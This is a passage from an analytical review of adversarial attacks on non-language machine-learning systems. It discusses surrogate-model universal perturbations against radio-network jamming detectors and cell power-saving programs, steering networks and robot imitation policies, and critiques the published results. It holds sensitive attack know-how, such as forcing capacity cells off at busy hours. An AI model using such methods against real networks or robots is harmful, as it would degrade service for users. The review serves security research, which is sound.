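Missing a jammer is therefore more harmful than raising a false alarm. A missed jammer leaves the phone with an encoding that fails much of the time, while a false alarm makes the base station adapt when the channel is clear, which should do little harm.

### Training a surrogate on observed decisions

Without the target's weights, the attacker trains a surrogate model to imitate its decisions:

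1. Record the target's inputs together with the decision it makes on each. For the jamming detector, the researchers used 3,000 spectrograms.
2. Divide the records into a training set and a validation set with the same share of each label.
3. Train several types of network on the training set, and stop each one when its results on the validation set no longer improve.
4. Keep the network that agrees with the target on the largest share of the validation set. This share is the cloning accuracy.

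The attacker needs only the target's final decisions, not the probabilities behind them. The method also works better when the sample closely resembles the target's usual inputs. In the experiment, all the spectrograms came from one laboratory set-up with one phone, one radio frequency and one kind of jamming signal. A surrogate for a detector in a city network would have to handle far more variety.

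Gajjar and colleagues tried four unrelated types of surrogate. DenseNet and ResNet are deep image classifiers, MobileNet is a lighter one designed for phones, and the fourth has a single layer. For comparison, they also trained a surrogate with the target's architecture. This report calls that a grey-box attack, and the researchers treat it as the attacker's best case.

They then ran the 2016 algorithm for universal perturbations on each surrogate, replacing its DeepFool steps with FGSM steps. In a separate test of four ways to compute the steps, FGSM gave the strongest universal perturbation, although DeepFool did best when the perturbation was input-specific. The result for universal perturbations agrees with Tekgul and Asokan's finding on copied game agents, where DeepFool's perturbations transferred less well than gradient-based ones.

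### A close copy does not guarantee transfer

The table gives the target's accuracy when the attacker adds each surrogate's universal perturbation to its inputs. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Cloning accuracy | Target's accuracy, ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own architecture | 0.989 | 0.902 | 0.603 | 0.358 |
| DenseNet | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.745 | 0.373 |
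| MobileNet | 0.828 | 0.969 | 0.847 | 0.598 |
| One layer | 0.623 | 0.992 | 0.898 | 0.720 |
| ResNet | 0.988 | 0.963 | 0.895 | 0.764 |

At the largest budget, DenseNet's perturbation worked almost as well as the one from the target's own architecture. ResNet matched the target's output on 98.8% of pictures, nearly as many as DenseNet, but its perturbation was the weakest of the five. The one-layer network's perturbation worked better than ResNet's, although that network matched the target's output on only 62.3% of pictures.

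Cloning accuracy compares two models on ordinary inputs, whereas a perturbation creates an unusual input. Suppose two measurements always rise and fall together in normal operation, and one model uses the first to make its decision while another uses the second. They agree on every normal input, so the cloning accuracy is 1. But a perturbation that lowers only the first measurement can change the first model's decision but not the second's.

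An attacker who follows step 4 would choose DenseNet, which is also the best of the four unrelated surrogates at ε = 0.5. This only weakly supports the selection rule, because ResNet was just 0.8 percentage points behind in cloning accuracy and would have been a poor choice. The table has one value for each combination and no measure of how much it would vary if the researchers retrained the surrogates. The gap between 0.373 and 0.764 is probably too large to come from variation between training runs, but the gap between 0.358 and 0.373 is too small to support much of a conclusion.

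The dataset contains equal numbers of clean and jammed signals, so a perturbation that forced the same answer every time would leave the accuracy at 0.5. The accuracies of 0.358 and 0.373 are lower than that. If the test pictures had the same balance, these two perturbations must have changed some decisions in each direction. A single shift can't do that to a linear classifier, so either the target's decision boundary must be curved or the limits on pixel values must have made the same pattern act differently on different pictures.

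Accuracy is nevertheless an awkward measure of harm here, because it counts false alarms and missed jammers equally. With equal numbers of jammed and clean test pictures, an accuracy of 0.373 means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to about 125%, so the detector could be missing anywhere from 25% to 100% of the jamming. Gajjar and colleagues used an untargeted perturbation, reasoning that the detector has only two outputs and that changing either one is enough. Chiejina and colleagues had instead aimed their perturbations at the harmful error, an answer of "no interference" when a jammer is present.

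### Large budgets

The attack also needs large perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the published distortions suggest, ε = 0.5 allows any pixel to change by half the full range. The image experiments of 2016 used 10/255, or about 0.04, and the main attacks on Atari agents used 0.01. At ε = 0.1, which is more than either, the jamming detector was still right at least 90% of the time under the universal perturbations, and at least 96% of the time when the attack used an unrelated surrogate.

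At ε = 0.5, the universal patterns changed each number by about 0.12 to 0.17 on average, or roughly 30 to 45 levels on a scale of 255. This is less than the limit allows but still a large change. Chiejina and colleagues noted that a person could see the difference in a spectrogram altered by their own attack at ε = 0.03.

Nobody normally looks at these pictures, so it may not matter much whether a person could see the perturbations. Detection by a program that checks the stored measurements is more relevant. The researchers did not test this, but they propose such monitoring as future work.

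They also called their black-box attack comparable to the white-box attack of 2024, with a difference of 0.09 in ε. That difference is nearly as large as the ε of 0.1 at which the white-box attack had reduced accuracy to zero.

A second version of the detector reads four measurements instead of a picture: signal quality, data rate, the share of data blocks that fail and the encoding in use. Its surrogate had a cloning accuracy of 0.977, and the universal perturbation succeeded against this version too. The four measurements constrain one another, as packet counts and durations do in an intrusion detector. A high data rate with a high failure rate and a slow encoding would look wrong to an engineer. The algorithm does not keep the altered values consistent, so a simple check might catch some of them.

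### Comparison with input-specific perturbations

For the same ε, input-specific FGSM perturbations did more damage than universal ones with every surrogate and at every budget tested. They also changed the pictures more, because FGSM moves nearly every number by the full ε, while the universal patterns moved each number by about a quarter to a third of ε at the largest budget. Gajjar and colleagues therefore compared universal perturbations at ε = 0.5 with input-specific ones at ε = 0.2, so that the average distortion was similar.

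| Surrogate | Universal: accuracy | Universal: distortion | Input-specific: accuracy | Input-specific: distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own architecture | 0.358 | 0.151 | 0.058 | 0.188 |
| DenseNet | 0.373 | 0.159 | 0.662 | 0.194 |
| MobileNet | 0.598 | 0.159 | 0.636 | 0.194 |
| One layer | 0.720 | 0.122 | 0.810 | 0.194 |
| ResNet | 0.764 | 0.168 | 0.503 | 0.194 |

The paper concludes that universal perturbations gave better results for all the cloned architectures. Its figures contradict this for ResNet, where the input-specific attack lowered accuracy to 0.503 and the universal one only to 0.764. The input-specific attack's slightly larger distortion doesn't explain the gap, because at ε = 0.1 its distortion was only 0.100 and it still lowered accuracy to 0.707.

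The surrogate with the target's own architecture is a second, larger exception, and the study's averages exclude it. Across the other four surrogates, universal perturbations lowered the target's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points more than input-specific ones did. When all five are included, input-specific perturbations instead lowered it by 2.9 points more.

DenseNet is the only model for which the universal perturbation clearly did better. It lowered accuracy to 0.373 with a distortion of 0.159, while the input-specific attack lowered it only to 0.398, even with a distortion of 0.277. This may be because a perturbation fitted to a single picture exploits peculiarities of the surrogate, while one that has to work on hundreds of pictures relies on features that the target shares. But that doesn't explain why ResNet's universal perturbation didn't also transfer well.

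### The argument from time

The stronger argument for a universal perturbation is that the attacker can compute it in advance. Gajjar and colleagues measured how long it took to compute one FGSM perturbation, which was 1.4 seconds on MobileNet and 4 seconds on DenseNet, but an xApp must finish its cycle in under a second. They calculate that at those speeds the attacker would miss 64.5% of spectrograms with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet.

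Both percentages imply a new spectrogram about every half second. Eight arrive in the 4 seconds that DenseNet needs, so the attacker can alter only one of the eight. Even this may overestimate what the attacker can do, because the target could read a spectrogram before its perturbation is ready. Methods that take many steps were even slower.

These times depend heavily on hardware and software. FGSM needs only one gradient, and Tekgul and colleagues computed it for a game agent's network in 1.3 milliseconds. Gajjar and colleagues do not specify the hardware they used for timing, but the server that ran their controller had a 24-core processor. A graphics processor would probably be much faster.

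The size of the surrogate also matters. Chiejina and colleagues measured a full cycle of the picture-based detector at 545.7 milliseconds. Fetching the radio samples took half of this time, and running the model took only 44 milliseconds. Their input-specific attacks used this small model directly and degraded live traffic despite the time limit. FGSM did slightly more harm than five-step PGD, which they attributed to FGSM's speed.

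An attacker could therefore avoid the delay by using a small surrogate. A surrogate with the target's architecture would be fast and effective, but the attacker would have to guess that architecture. The one-layer network is also fast and requires no guess, and input-specific perturbations computed on it lowered the target's accuracy to 0.568 at ε = 0.3 and 0.472 at ε = 0.5. The timings show that input-specific attacks are impractical with a large surrogate on this equipment, but they do not rule out such attacks on xApps in general.

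### Effects on a live link

To measure the effect on the network, the researchers connected a phone-like device to a base station by radio, sent data from it and switched on a jammer. They compared the network's normal operation with its operation under a universal perturbation and under input-specific FGSM. Both attacks used MobileNet as the surrogate because DenseNet was too slow for the input-specific attack.

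When the detector was not attacked, it recognised the jamming and the base station adapted the encoding. Under the universal perturbation, the detector missed the jamming, so the base station kept the fixed encoding. More data blocks failed, and throughput, the rate at which data got through, dropped. The input-specific attack had a weaker and less regular effect because the detector still received some unaltered pictures and classified those correctly.

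This experiment follows the error further than most of the radio studies do, from the perturbed input to the base station's action and then to the traffic. The results are distribution curves without average losses, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The comparison between the two attacks also depends on MobileNet's 1.4 seconds, because the input-specific attack would have reached more of the pictures on a faster machine.

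The control loop here is short. A wrong encoding affects the current traffic, but the jammer keeps transmitting and the next spectrogram looks much the same, so errors don't build up as they can when a robot drifts off course. An attacker who stops adding the perturbation should lose the effect within a cycle or so, which is why Gajjar and colleagues say an attack on an xApp must be sustained.

### The power-saving program

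The second target is an rApp that switches cells on and off. In the emulated network, each sector of a site has one coverage cell, which reaches phones up to about 2 kilometres away, and two capacity cells, which add speed within about 300 metres. When few people are using the network, the coverage cell can serve everyone and the capacity cells waste power.

The model's input is the load on the sector's three cells and on neighbouring cells. The load is the share of a cell's resource blocks, its units of time and frequency, that are in use. From these numbers, a small convolutional network picks one of six outputs:

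- switch on capacity cell 1, capacity cell 2 or both
- switch off capacity cell 1, capacity cell 2 or both

Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked it on real measurements from a city's mobile network, taken every 15 minutes for 40 days.

The model has six outputs, and some wrong ones do more harm than others. Switching on an unneeded cell wastes electricity, while switching off both capacity cells at a busy hour slows every phone in the sector. The researchers therefore used a targeted universal perturbation. The algorithm is the same as before, except that each extra change must move the surrogate's decision to the chosen output, not just to a different one.

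The table shows how often the model gave the chosen output (targeted success) and how often it gave any wrong one, at ε = 0.5:

| Surrogate | Cloning accuracy | Targeted success | Any wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own model | 0.998 | 78.6% | 95.3% |
| MobileNet | 0.996 | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet | 0.998 | 59.1% | 89.6% |
| One layer | 0.845 | 32.7% | 68.5% |
| DenseNet | 0.994 | 32.4% | 63.8% |

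(Gajjar and colleagues describe the first row as a white-box attack on the target. Its cloning accuracy is slightly below 1, however, and a model should agree with itself every time. The row may instead come from a retrained copy, as with the jamming detector.)

Cloning accuracy again poorly predicts how well an attack works. DenseNet agreed with the target on 99.4% of inputs and the one-layer network on 84.5%, but their perturbations worked about equally often. An attacker who picked the most accurate of the four unrelated copies would have chosen ResNet, whose targeted success rate was almost ten percentage points lower than MobileNet's.

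The ranking of the surrogates also changed between the two programs. DenseNet was the best unrelated surrogate against the jamming detector and the worst against the power-saving program, while ResNet rose from last to second of the four. A surrogate that works well against one program may therefore work poorly against another, and an attacker who can't try perturbations on the target has no obvious way to tell which surrogate will work.

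### Why a larger budget sometimes worked less well

A larger ε should help the attacker, who is always free to use less of it. Targeted success on the target's own model did rise at every step. With the three deep surrogates, it sometimes fell:

| Surrogate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own model | 8.8% | 18.7% | 41.2% | 52.4% | 78.6% |
| MobileNet | 1.2% | 14.6% | 11.4% | 20.9% | 68.8% |
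| ResNet | 3.3% | 1.4% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| DenseNet | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 32.4% |
| One layer | 5.9% | 14.5% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 32.7% |

Gajjar and colleagues suggest clipping is the likely cause. A cell's load can't be less than 0 or more than 100%, so the software sets any perturbed value outside that range to the nearest limit. The target then receives a different pattern from the one the attacker computed.

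Suppose the input has two loads, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, each capped at 1.0. The surrogate's score for the attacker's chosen output is a − b, so the best pattern raises a by ε and lowers b by ε. The target's true score for that output is 2a + b. With ε = 0.1, the loads become 1.0 and 0.4, and the target's score rises by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. With ε = 0.3, the cap holds a at 1.0 instead of 1.2, while b falls to 0.2. The target's score changes by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the larger budget pushes the target away from the chosen output. The surrogate's score still rises more with the larger budget, by 0.4 instead of 0.2.

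In this example, clipping does harm only because the surrogate copies the target's model imperfectly. This would explain why success rose steadily on the target's own model, where the same limits on the load apply.

The ups and downs could also arise partly because a larger perturbation can carry an input through the region for the chosen output and into the region for another. DenseNet's result at ε = 0.2 fits a perturbation that leads to the wrong region, since 23.2% of the outputs were wrong but none was the chosen one. Some of the ups and downs may also be chance, because the attacker computes a new pattern for each ε and the 2016 algorithm's result depends on the order of the inputs in the sample. Repeated runs would be needed to tell.

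### Two different measures of distortion

The study defines average distortion for both programs as the Euclidean length of the change, averaged over inputs. The published values do not seem to follow the same formula.

For the jamming detector, the reported distortion of FGSM with ε = 0.05 is 0.050 on most surrogates. This matches the average change per input number, not the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The input has 49,152 numbers, so changing each by 0.05 gives a length of 0.05 × √49,152 ≈ 11, more than 200 times the reported value. At larger budgets, the reported distortion is slightly below ε, as expected if the software clips some pixels.

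For the power-saving program, a universal perturbation with ε = 0.05 has a reported distortion of up to 0.232. This figure makes sense as the length of the perturbation vector, but not as an average change per number, since no number may change by more than 0.05. If n numbers each change by 0.05, the length is 0.05 × √n, which reaches 0.232 when n is about 22. The program's input includes loads from several cells, so it could easily contain that many numbers.

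The distortions of 0.151 for the jamming detector and 1.386 for the power-saving program, both at ε = 0.5 with the target's own architecture, are therefore on different scales, so distortion cannot be compared between the two programs. Measured as a length, the jamming detector's distortion would be at least 33. Comparisons within each table are still valid, including the one between universal and input-specific perturbations of spectrograms.

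If cell loads run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can make a cell that is 80% full appear 30% full to the power-saving program. Switching off a cell with a load of 30% may be sensible, so the model might be responding correctly to false data. An attacker who can alter the measurements this much hardly needs an adversarial perturbation. At ε = 0.1, where the change is small enough to pass for ordinary variation, perturbations made with the best unrelated surrogate produced the attacker's chosen output in only 14.6% of attempts.

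### Scale instead of speed

An rApp has minutes to decide, so the attacker has time to compute a fresh perturbation for each input. Gajjar and colleagues compared the targeted universal perturbation with PGD at ε = 0.5. PGD with DenseNet as the surrogate had the highest targeted success, followed by the universal perturbation from MobileNet. PGD also distorted the inputs more (1.402 compared with 1.171).

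The universal perturbation's advantage over PGD here is mainly that it saves computing time. PGD took 29.75 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each, while the universal perturbation could be added immediately. The researchers argue that this makes PGD impractical for an attack on thousands of cells. If the program decides every 15 minutes, as often as the city's network recorded its load, one machine could compute about 250 perturbations between decisions. That is enough for a neighbourhood but not for a large city, although an attacker with more machines could divide the work.

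DenseNet was the best surrogate for PGD but the worst for the universal perturbation, on the same target and at the same ε. Even for a single program, there may be no one best surrogate, because which one works best also depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation.

### Two capacity cells off at a busy hour

The researchers ran the power-saving program in a commercial emulator of phones and cells to see how a successful attack would affect users. The emulated network had three coverage cells, each overlapping two capacity cells. Ten phones stayed connected to each coverage cell, while the number in each capacity cell varied between 0 and 55.

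The attack made the program switch off two of the six capacity cells at peak time. Their phones moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which had to share its resource blocks among all of them, and the network's data rate dropped suddenly. If each of a sector's three cells can deliver 100 megabits per second and 60 phones are using them, each phone gets an average of 5 megabits per second. That average falls to 1.7 when only the coverage cell is left on.

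Gajjar and colleagues show the drop as a curve and call it significant, but don't give a percentage. They chose an attack that had worked, so the curve shows the effect of a successful attack rather than the average over all attempts. They also measured the drop in an emulator, whereas the jamming experiment used real radio links.

The power-saving program has a stronger feedback loop than the jamming detector. Once the capacity cells go off, the load on the coverage cell jumps, and that load is part of the program's next input. Without a perturbation, the program should switch the cells back on. To keep them off, the fixed pattern must also work on an overloaded sector, which may be rare in the measurements the attacker used to compute the pattern. The targeted success rates come from recorded data, in which the program's decisions do not affect the next input, so they can't show how long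 an attacker could keep the cells off.

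## Steering models and robot arms trained by imitation

Recording a person doing a physical task is often easier than defining a reward for it. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on such recordings. Each example pairs the sensor readings with the person's action, and the policy learns to predict the action from the readings. This is supervised learning, as with image classifiers, but the output is usually a list of numbers instead of a label.

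In the simplest version, training minimises the average squared error over N recorded pairs of an observation s and an action a:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

An attacker can use the same formula and look for a perturbation that makes L large.

The recordings used to train a cloned policy cover only situations that the demonstrator encountered. Even without an attack, a policy that strays from these situations has no examples to follow, so it makes larger errors and strays further. An attacker may therefore only need to cause the first few errors.

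### A fixed pattern on a steering network

Driving was an early use of behaviour cloning. In the late 1980s, a three-layer network called ALVINN learned to steer a vehicle on public roads, and in 2016 researchers at NVIDIA trained a much larger network to turn images from one front camera into steering commands. In *Adversarial Driving* (2021), Wu, Yunas and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's design with input-specific and universal perturbations.

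The network takes a colour picture of 160 by 320 pixels and outputs a number y between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). The attacker tries either to raise y to steer the car right or to lower it to steer the car left. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes y by more than random noise of the same strength does.

Their input-specific attack is FGSM applied to y. To compute the universal perturbation v, they go through a recorded drive one picture at a time:

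1. If the network already steers in the chosen direction with v added, go on to the next picture.
2. Otherwise, follow the gradient until the sign of y changes.
3. Add a small fraction of that change to v (one two-thousandth, with the settings used) and clip v to the budget.

The 2016 algorithm for images adds the whole change at step 2. Adding only a small fraction of it keeps any single picture from having much influence on v.

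The table gives the average absolute change in y over 800 attacks. The budget ε appears to be in grey levels out of 255.

| ε | Random noise | Universal | Input-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.111 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.129 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.113 | 1.490 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.128 | 2.447 |

At ε = 1, the universal perturbation changed the steering 55 times as much as noise did, but less than a quarter as much as the input-specific attack did. Even with a tenth of the budget, the input-specific attack had a larger effect than the universal perturbation.

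Raising the perturbation limit ε above 2 did not make the attack more effective. Wu and colleagues explain that a stronger pattern v raises the output on some pictures and lowers it on others. In a linear network, a fixed v would shift every output equally. The search may also never reach the larger limits, because each picture adds so little to v.

The values in the table are average absolute changes, which count pushes to the left and right equally, so a value of 0.11 does not mean that the car drifts steadily to one side.

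The researchers also ran the attacks while the car was driving in a simulator. The input-specific attack drove it off the road within seconds. The universal attack made it hard to control at sharp corners, which they show in a video but do not quantify. A weak steering error would probably matter more at a sharp corner because there is less time and room to correct it than on a straight road, where the camera still shows the car drifting and the network can steer back.

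The advantage of the universal perturbation was that the attacker didn't need to read the camera's pictures or compute gradients during the drive. Speed was not a reason to prefer it, because the input-specific attack handled 20 to 30 pictures a second even on a laptop processor.

*UniAda* extends the attack to steering and speed at once, and adjusts the weight of each goal during the search so that neither dominates. On three driving models, it changed the steering angle by an average of 3.5° to 29° and the speed by 11 to 22 km/h. It computes a separate perturbation for each short driving video, so the pattern is universal only across the frames of one scene. The videos are recorded, so a wrong steering angle never changes what the camera sees next. According to *AD²* (2026), researchers have rarely tested how well driving networks of this kind withstand attacks while the networks control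 a car.

### Five ways to clone a demonstration

Robot arms provide a better test, because researchers can run a whole task in simulation and see whether it succeeds. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Attacks On Modern Behavior Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared five algorithms under the same universal attack. Each policy learns a single task, unlike large robot models that follow instructions in ordinary language.

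The five algorithms differ mainly in how they handle demonstrators who disagree. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left, recorded as −1, and half pass it on the right, recorded as +1. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. Vanilla BC, the simplest algorithm, has this problem because it minimizes squared error. The attack on it increases the squared error between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.

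LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and predicts a mixture of bell curves over actions, so it can put one peak on the left and another on the right. The attack lowers the likelihood of the demonstrated actions under this mixture, which training had raised.

Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) doesn't output an action directly. It learns a score, called the energy, for each combination of observation and action, and training gives demonstrated actions a lower energy than random alternatives. To act, the policy draws many random candidates, keeps mostly those with low energy, varies them slightly and repeats. The attack raises the energy of the correct action relative to the others. With a single alternative, the loss is

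−log( e^(−E) / (e^(−E) + e^(−E′)) )

where E is the energy of the correct action and E′ that of the alternative. If E = 1 and E′ = 3, the loss is 0.13. A perturbation that raises E to 3 makes the two actions equally attractive, and the loss rises to 0.69.

Diffusion Policy turns random numbers into a sequence of actions by removing noise in many small steps, guided by the camera pictures. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, then the policy plans again. In training, the network receives demonstrated actions with known noise added and learns to predict that noise. The attack makes this prediction worse.

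VQ-BET compresses short stretches of movement into entries in a learned codebook. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts which entries come next, and another output adjusts the resulting movement. The attack increases the errors in both the predicted entries and the adjustment.

In each case, the attacker raises the loss that training was meant to lower. This makes it easy to apply one method to all five algorithms, but for some of them the loss is only loosely related to what the robot does. Diffusion Policy's loss, for example, measures the error in one noise prediction, not in the actions produced after the last denoising step.

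### The attack and the tasks

The attack is a version of the average-gradient method for images. On each pass through the demonstrations, the attacker sums the gradients for all the pictures into G and then updates v:

v ← clip( v + α · sign(G), −ε, ε )

Because of the sign, every pixel value moves by the same amount α, however large its gradient.

Unlike some attacks on image classifiers, the one by Kalra and colleagues does not cap the loss on each image, so a few extreme cases can dominate the total. A stronger universal attack may therefore exist.

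The tests used three simulated tasks. In Lift, the arm picks up a small cube. In Can, it moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod, which requires precise alignment. The policy receives 84 by 84 pixel pictures from a front camera and a wrist camera, and the attack alters both. The policy also receives the gripper's position, which the attack doesn't change, but it has to locate the object from the altered pictures.

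The perturbation budget is 16/256, or 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 1.6 times the limit used for ImageNet photographs. Each white-box result comes from 150 attempts, made from 50 starting positions with each of three random seeds.

### White-box results

The table gives the task success rate without an attack and under a perturbation computed on the policy's own weights.

| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
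|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| IBC | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

On Can and Square, every policy that could do the task became almost unable to do it. Diffusion Policy is the clearest case because it was by far the best policy on Square, the hardest task, and it fell from 0.96 to 0.01.

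IBC succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on Can and Square before the attack, so its success rate could barely fall, and these results don't measure its robustness. They also don't support the claim by Kalra and colleagues that the attacks reduced success by over 90% across all algorithms on these two tasks. IBC's only informative result is on Lift, where its success rate fell by seven percentage points, less than the ten-point spread between seeds.

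The researchers conclude that implicit policies (IBC and Diffusion Policy) are more robust than explicit ones. The evidence for Diffusion Policy is weak. Under attack, it kept about half its success on Lift, but so did VQ-BET, which they class as explicit, and on Can and Square it did no better than the rest. The spread between seeds on Lift was also very large (0.34 for Diffusion Policy and 0.35 for VQ-BET), so the attack must have worked much better with some seeds than others.

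In a repeat of the Lift experiment with perturbation budgets up to 0.125, most of the policies lost much of their success even at small budgets, while IBC again held up best.

Other researchers had already attacked some of these policies. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* covers both input-specific attacks on diffusion policies and perturbations computed in advance. The universal attack on the steering network also came from a recorded drive, although Kalra and colleagues describe that study as dealing only with attacks computed during operation. They add a comparison across algorithms and test whether the perturbations work without access to the target's weights.

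### A retrained copy of the same policy

In the grey-box test, the attacker computes v on a separately trained policy that uses the same algorithm as the target. Each result comes from 60 attempts. Kalra and colleagues also measured success under random noise within the same perturbation budget, which shows how much of the damage any disturbance would cause. The table omits IBC.

| Task and policy | Random noise | v from another copy | v from the policy itself |
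|---|---|---|---|
| Lift: Vanilla BC | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Lift: LSTM-GMM | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Lift: Diffusion Policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Lift: VQ-BET | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Can: Vanilla BC | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Can: LSTM-GMM | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Can: Diffusion Policy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Can: VQ-BET | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Square: Vanilla BC | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Square: LSTM-GMM | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
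| Square: Diffusion Policy | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Square: VQ-BET | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

On Lift, a perturbation computed from one copy of a policy often failed against another copy that differed only in its weights. VQ-BET's success rate fell to 0.41 under a perturbation computed from its own weights but stayed at 1.00 under one from another copy. Vanilla BC's fell to 0.07 under its own perturbation and to 0.77 under another copy's. White-box results on this task therefore greatly overstate what an attacker could do with access only to a near-identical policy.

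On Can and Square, most of the perturbations worked almost as well on another copy. The most striking example is Diffusion Policy, which another copy's perturbation hardly affected on Lift but reduced to zero success on Can.

Small differences in the table mean little, because a gap of even 14 points can easily arise by chance. Vanilla BC succeeded in 64% of attempts on Square under random noise and 50% with no disturbance, although the noise is unlikely to have helped.

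### Perturbations from a different algorithm

In the black-box test, the attacker computes the perturbation v on a surrogate policy trained with a different algorithm from the target's. The attacker is still fairly well informed, because the surrogate does the same task, uses the same camera views and appears to have been trained on the same public demonstrations.

The next table shows the success rates on Square. Each row is a source of the perturbation, and each column is a target. The cells where the two match repeat the grey-box results, and the others come from 90 attempts each.

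| Source of v | Vanilla BC | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Vanilla BC | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| IBC | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| VQ-BET | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

Perturbations computed against Diffusion Policy worked on all the other policies. They cut VQ-BET's success rate to 0.22, compared with 0.68 under random noise, and almost completely disabled Vanilla BC and LSTM-GMM. But perturbations computed against the other algorithms left Diffusion Policy's success rate at 0.87 or higher, not far below its 0.96 under random noise.

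Diffusion Policy was more vulnerable on Can than on Square. Its success rate on Can was 0.99 under noise but fell to 0.31 under a perturbation from Vanilla BC, so its resistance on Square does not seem to be a general property of the algorithm.

A surrogate can also be useful without being good at the task. IBC never completed Square, even when it wasn't under attack, but its perturbation reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate to 0.01 and VQ-BET's to 0.41. The same perturbation had no visible effect on Vanilla BC. Accuracy was also a poor guide to a surrogate's usefulness with the jamming detector.

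Kalra and colleagues find that perturbations are generally strongest when they come from a policy trained with the same algorithm as the target. This holds for Diffusion Policy and, on Can and Square, for VQ-BET. It doesn't hold for LSTM-GMM on Lift or Can. On Can, a perturbation from Diffusion Policy reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate to 0.11, while one from another LSTM-GMM copy reduced it only to 0.48. An attacker who knows the target's algorithm therefore does not always gain by using the same one.

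### How much of the damage noise alone would do

According to the study's conclusion, black-box perturbations reduced success by up to 88% on Lift, 99% on Can and 100% on Square among policies that originally succeeded at least half the time. These drops need to be compared with the effect of noise.

On Lift, a perturbation from IBC cut LSTM-GMM's success rate from 0.95 to 0.11, a drop of 88%. Random noise alone cut it to 0.41, so noise would account for 54 of the 84 percentage points lost. Compared with the success rate under noise, the perturbation reduced success by 73%. This figure is uncertain because the results under noise varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.36.

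The 88% figure comes from one unusually fragile policy, and no other policy showed much black-box transfer on Lift. Vanilla BC's success rate never fell below 0.93, and Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET stayed at 0.99 or above. IBC's success rate was 0.77 at worst, compared with 0.76 under noise.

The figure for Can is more convincing. A perturbation from Diffusion Policy lowered Vanilla BC from 0.76 to 0.01, while noise lowered it only to 0.72. On Square, LSTM-GMM fell from 0.51 to 0.00, while noise lowered it to 0.41.

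The noise in this comparison is also weaker than its budget of ε allows. Kalra and colleagues drew each value uniformly from −ε to ε, so the typical change is ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. Repeated sign steps can push most entries of v to ε or −ε, so v may be up to 1.7 times as long as the noise. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly adding or subtracting the full ε at each pixel. Noise of that kind would probably narrow the gap between the effects of noise and perturbation for a policy as sensitive as LSTM-GMM on Lift. It would matter less for Diffusion Policy on Can, which was hardly affected by noise.

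### Why the results differ between tasks and algorithms

All five algorithms use a ResNet-18 network to process the camera images. Each policy's network is trained separately, so the weights differ, but similar networks trained on the same images may learn to rely on similar features. A perturbation that disrupts those features would then work on several policies.

An earlier version of the study includes a partial test of this idea. The researchers computed perturbations with ResNet-18 and added them to the inputs of policies that used the deeper ResNet-50 on the Can task. Success fell from 0.70 to 0.34 for Vanilla BC and from 0.88 to 0.30 for Diffusion Policy, but stayed at 0.70 for VQ-BET. Perturbations can therefore transfer between networks that aren't identical. However, both networks are ResNets, and the results table has no comparison with noise.

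A shared network type is not enough for a perturbation to transfer between policies. On Lift, perturbations computed on a copy with the same network and algorithm often had no effect. On Square, the perturbation from Diffusion Policy disabled Vanilla BC, but the one from Vanilla BC barely affected Diffusion Policy. Similarity between the two policies alone cannot explain this difference, since it is the same in both directions.

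The tasks' different tolerances for error fit more of the results. The cube in Lift is 4 centimetres wide, so a gripper that closes a little off-centre can still pick it up, while the same error in Square leaves the nut beside the rod. A perturbation that loses some strength when transferred to another policy might still ruin a precise task. This would explain why white-box and transferred attacks both did more damage on Can and Square than on Lift.

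Kalra and colleagues did not test tolerance separately. The three tasks also differ in their objects, movements and the policies trained for them, any of which could matter. A direct test would keep the task and policy fixed and change only how precise the robot has to be, for instance by enlarging the hole in the nut. Low tolerance also can't be the whole explanation, since random noise left Diffusion Policy's success on Square at 0.96.

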